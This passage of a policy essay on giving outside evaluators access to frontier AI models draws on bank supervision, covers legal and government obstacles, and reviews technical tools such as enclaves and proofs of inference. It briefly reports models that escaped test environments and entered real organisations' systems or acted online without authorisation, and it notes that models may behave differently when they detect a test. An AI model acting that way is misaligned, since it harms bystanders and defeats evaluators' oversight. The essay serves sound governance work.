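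The public sees much less of bank supervision than it would need to see of AI evaluation. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders usually learn what supervisors knew only after a bank has failed. The OCC also depends financially on the banks it supervises. Their fees provide most of its budget, and a bank that dislikes the OCC can often move to another supervisor by changing its charter.

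People have long worried that examiners who work in a bank every day come to adopt the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Many of the staff he interviewed described a culture of deference to the banks, and one said that new colleagues could be captured within weeks. But interviews conducted after a crisis can't show how much more lenient the examiners had become.

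*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses better data. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The researchers linked this leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to more limited resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

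Closeness can also help. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), found that after the OCC closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. Presumably the distant supervisors knew less, or the banks expected them to notice less.

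Neither study isolates the effect of stationing examiners inside the bank, so the fear about embedded staff remains plausible but unmeasured. On balance, the evidence favours keeping examiners close to the bank, provided that their jobs and budget depend on someone else. It also suggests that who they depend on matters, since a supervisor with a stake in the local economy was more lenient even without personal ties to the bank.

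Knowledge and legal power still aren't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator with a statutory right of entry would need the backing of a regulator willing to act.

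### Shallow, slow and contested

A company can comply with an access law and still give evaluators less access than some companies give voluntarily. METR's staff at Anthropic use internal tools and talk to colleagues freely, while an Illinois auditor may have to read selected records in a supervised room. Legal minimums also tend to become the norm, because a company with a clean statutory audit has less reason to invite anyone who would look deeper. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the audit report to state what access the auditor had. The Senate's version of the Illinois act partly does this by requiring the report to describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

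The law is also slow. A yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, which can be replaced within a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by December. In the EU, the Commission normally asks for documents first and may hold a structured dialogue with the company before it requests access. These steps are fair to the company, but a dangerous model could be in use for months in the meantime.

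Companies can go to court as well. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine under the AI Act. In the United States, a developer could argue that a state's demands expose its trade secrets or conflict with federal policy. The federal government might support the developer, since a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Developers might not win, but a lawsuit can block evaluators' access while the model is still new enough for the evaluation to matter.

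For these reasons, some people would rather start with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandating transparency first because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good objection to a law that lists particular tests, but a weaker one to a right of entry, which doesn't go out of date in the same way. Disclosure alone also leaves readers relying on the company's account.

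### Governments have interests too

An evaluator that gets its access through the government depends on the government. The American government buys and uses American companies' AI models, and it wants those companies to stay ahead of China's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears chilling development. A government evaluator who found a serious fault in a leading American model might have trouble publishing it, particularly if the military or an intelligence agency relied on that model.

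Government policy can also change quickly. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to report safety test results. Seventeen months later, he signed a new order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A company that withdraws access can expect criticism from the government, but evaluators have few places to complain when the government itself loses interest.

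Governments can write their own interests into the law. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an auditor would not have to check how a company manages the dangers of, for example, a model built for a lawful military operation. The exclusion may have good constitutional reasons, but it leaves some of the most consequential uses of AI out of the audit.

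The banking evidence suggests that a government will be more lenient towards companies that matter to its own economy. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has no audit requirement for frontier developers, while Illinois, where none of them is based, has one. Two states are far too few to establish a pattern, and California has been tougher than most. Still, the risk of leniency is a reason to give more than one government the right to examine models. The European Commission could examine an American model that the US government chose not to, and would have less reason to be lenient, though it might be more lenient with a European company.

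## Technical ways to give access without giving up control

Even when the law requires a company to give evaluators access, the company has to protect its secrets. It can't undo the theft of a model's weights, and a leaked training method could save a competitor months of work. Some technical tools reduce these risks by letting evaluators study a model that stays on the developer's servers. Others help evaluators check that the model they tested is the one customers get.

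### The security case for limiting access

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this as an example of accidental exposure. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with funding from Google.

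Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) describes two security incidents, including one in March in which an attacker stole an API key from a researcher's personal cloud server. The server ran an app written largely by AI, and a bug had silently disabled its login page. The attacker asked one of the researcher's AI agents for the key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR often saw heavy traffic and spurious errors, so it didn't notice at first. The developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR had no budget to run out.

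In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public website. The database should have covered only less sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

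METR keeps credentials for private models behind separate barriers, so the stolen key gave access only to public models. But in May some sensitive data was outside those barriers. METR has since hired a security lead, but a group of a few dozen people will struggle to match a large developer's defences.

Tests can also harm bystanders, especially when the model's safeguards are off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet through outside evaluators' test environments and entered three organisations' real systems. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by the evaluator Irregular. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's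 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The model was running without cyber safeguards, and testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents are a good reason to isolate test environments better, but a weaker reason to exclude outsiders, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own testing.

### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to build an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates the dangers of each kind of access. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. A dash means that the risk doesn't apply. These are their ratings for six of the eight risks:

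| Access | Model theft | Copying of methods | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
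| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. They call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

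The matrix gives the total risk of each kind of access, but a developer deciding whether to admit an evaluator should consider how much risk that evaluator adds. For example, queries have a high rating for jailbreaks, but every customer can already send them. Tampering is most dangerous when the altered model reaches users. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, the main remaining danger is that someone steals the copy before it is deleted.

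### Working on a model that stays with the developer

A research API can let an evaluator read a model's activations without holding its weights. The evaluator sends a text and specifies which layers to record. The developer's server runs the model and returns the activations from those layers. Companies already sell fine-tuning services that keep the weights on the developer's servers in the same way. However, outsiders who want a closed frontier model's activations need an individual agreement, such as Goodfire's with OpenAI.

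Activations take up a lot of space. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token. A transcript of 1,000 tokens then yields a billion numbers, or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A thousand such transcripts would fill 2 terabytes, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model at the same precision.

Limiting how much data leaves the network is an important defence against theft. If evaluators routinely took out terabytes, a thief copying the weights would be harder to notice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep sensitive models on isolated networks that allow API access and interpretability work but limit outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to go out on encrypted physical media.

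Evaluators can avoid most of this traffic by sending their code to the developer. For example, they can upload a probe, have the server apply it to each transcript, and get back one score per transcript. A thousand scores take a few kilobytes. But evaluators have to know in advance what to compute, whereas someone with the full activations can investigate unexpected results.

An evaluator can explore more freely in an isolated room, using a company computer that can reach the model but can't copy files elsewhere. Hurel and colleagues recommend such "no-export" environments, along with session logs and passwords that expire automatically. METR's staff at Anthropic already use company equipment.

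These arrangements mostly protect the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that one proposed research API would require the model's owner to view and approve all audit code. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and one that logs every query can tell what the evaluator suspects.

### Tests that neither side can copy

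Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, try to protect both sides with a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the computer's owner can't read. The test works as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud server. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
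2. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the questions and scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. If both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they chose in advance.

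The team used this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial Google model, with safety prompts that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI scored the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues say that the method adds less than 5% computing overhead and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

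This is progress since a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute, which tested the old model GPT-2 on five biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave.

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything. Google also owned the model and supplied the cloud server, and its own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

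The pilot also ran on a single processor, while the largest models need many. AVERI judged only the outputs, so the pilot didn't show that enclaves can support deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think they could. Fine-tuning inside an enclave may be harder still. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that using enclaves for training requires larger infrastructure changes and makes models harder to debug.

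### Checking that customers get the tested model

After an evaluation, a developer could serve customers a different model, perhaps a cheaper or more heavily compressed one. If the developer keeps the tested version available, an evaluator can send the same prompts to both and compare the answers.

Suppose the tested model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and the deployed model refuses 85%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a standard statistical test needs about 680 independent replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the deployed model instead refuses 89%, the test needs about 14,700 replies from each model.

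Such tests can show that two models differ, but they can't prove that two models are the same. A backdoor might leave the answers to every test prompt unchanged. A company could also recognise the evaluator's account and send only that account's queries to the tested model, so evaluators should use accounts that the company can't link to them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that identifying a model from its output is unreliable.

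Comparing activations is much more sensitive. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the activations behind each reply. A checker then runs the same text through the expected model and compares fingerprints. *TOPLOC* reports no false alarms or misses in tests with altered models, prompts and numerical precision. But the checker needs the weights, so for a closed model, the checker would have to be someone the developer trusts.

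Hardware attestation, the signed fingerprint that enclaves produce, can also show whether customers are using the same model that evaluators tested. If a company served customers from enclaves and the fingerprint covered the weights, an evaluator could compare it with the one from the test. This takes little extra computation, but the company would have to move its service into enclaves, and everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

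A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The company publishes a commitment, a file mathematically tied to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to a reply, which lets anyone check that those weights produced the reply. To show that the test and the product used the same weights, the evaluator needs proofs for its test replies under the same commitment as the product's.

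In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

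That is still a large improvement. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than normal use, citing work from 2024. The figures come from different set-ups, so they show only the rough scale of the change.

Proving every reply would be too expensive for most services, but a company could prove a random sample. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving 1 reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to computing costs. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, checking 300 random replies would expose this about 95% of the time. The company would have to record its replies before learning which to prove.

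FlashProve also needs more checking before a developer trusts it with secret weights. The team formally proved the protocol's main properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code match. The program that produces the proofs handles the weights but isn't formally verified, so a bug in it could leak information about them. The test on Llama put no secrets at risk because Llama's weights were already public.

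Even a perfect proof about the weights doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model. It also can't show that customers will see the behaviour the evaluator saw, because a model with the same weights can behave differently when it detects a test.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company computers and on-site work | In use | The company can watch the evaluator's work |
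| Fine-tuning service | In use | The company sees the training examples |
| API that returns activations | Depends on individual agreements | Large amounts of data leave the company |
| Double-blind test in an enclave | Pilots | Google helped verify its own set-up |
| Comparison of outputs | Usable now | Can't prove that two models are the same |
| Fingerprints of activations | Research method | The checker needs the weights |
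| Attestation of the deployed model | Hardware on sale | The company must serve customers from enclaves |
| FlashProve | Open-source prototype | 72 to 94 times the normal processor time |

### What the developer still decides

These tools weaken the argument that access is too dangerous, because a company that can run a test without exposing its weights needs another reason to refuse.

These tools still depend on the developer's cooperation. An evaluator can't use an enclave if the company won't load its model, and nobody outside the company can produce a proof about secret weights. Whichever side hosts the enclave can also shut it down. In the double-blind design, code runs only if both sides approve it, so the developer can veto any question. The tools don't limit these vetoes, but a contract could specify in advance which kinds of code the developer must accept and let the evaluator publish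 a list of refusals.

Technical tools also don't remove limits on publication. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and running its tests in an enclave wouldn't change that. They also can't replace access to people and records. No test of a model could have revealed the missing answer that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey.
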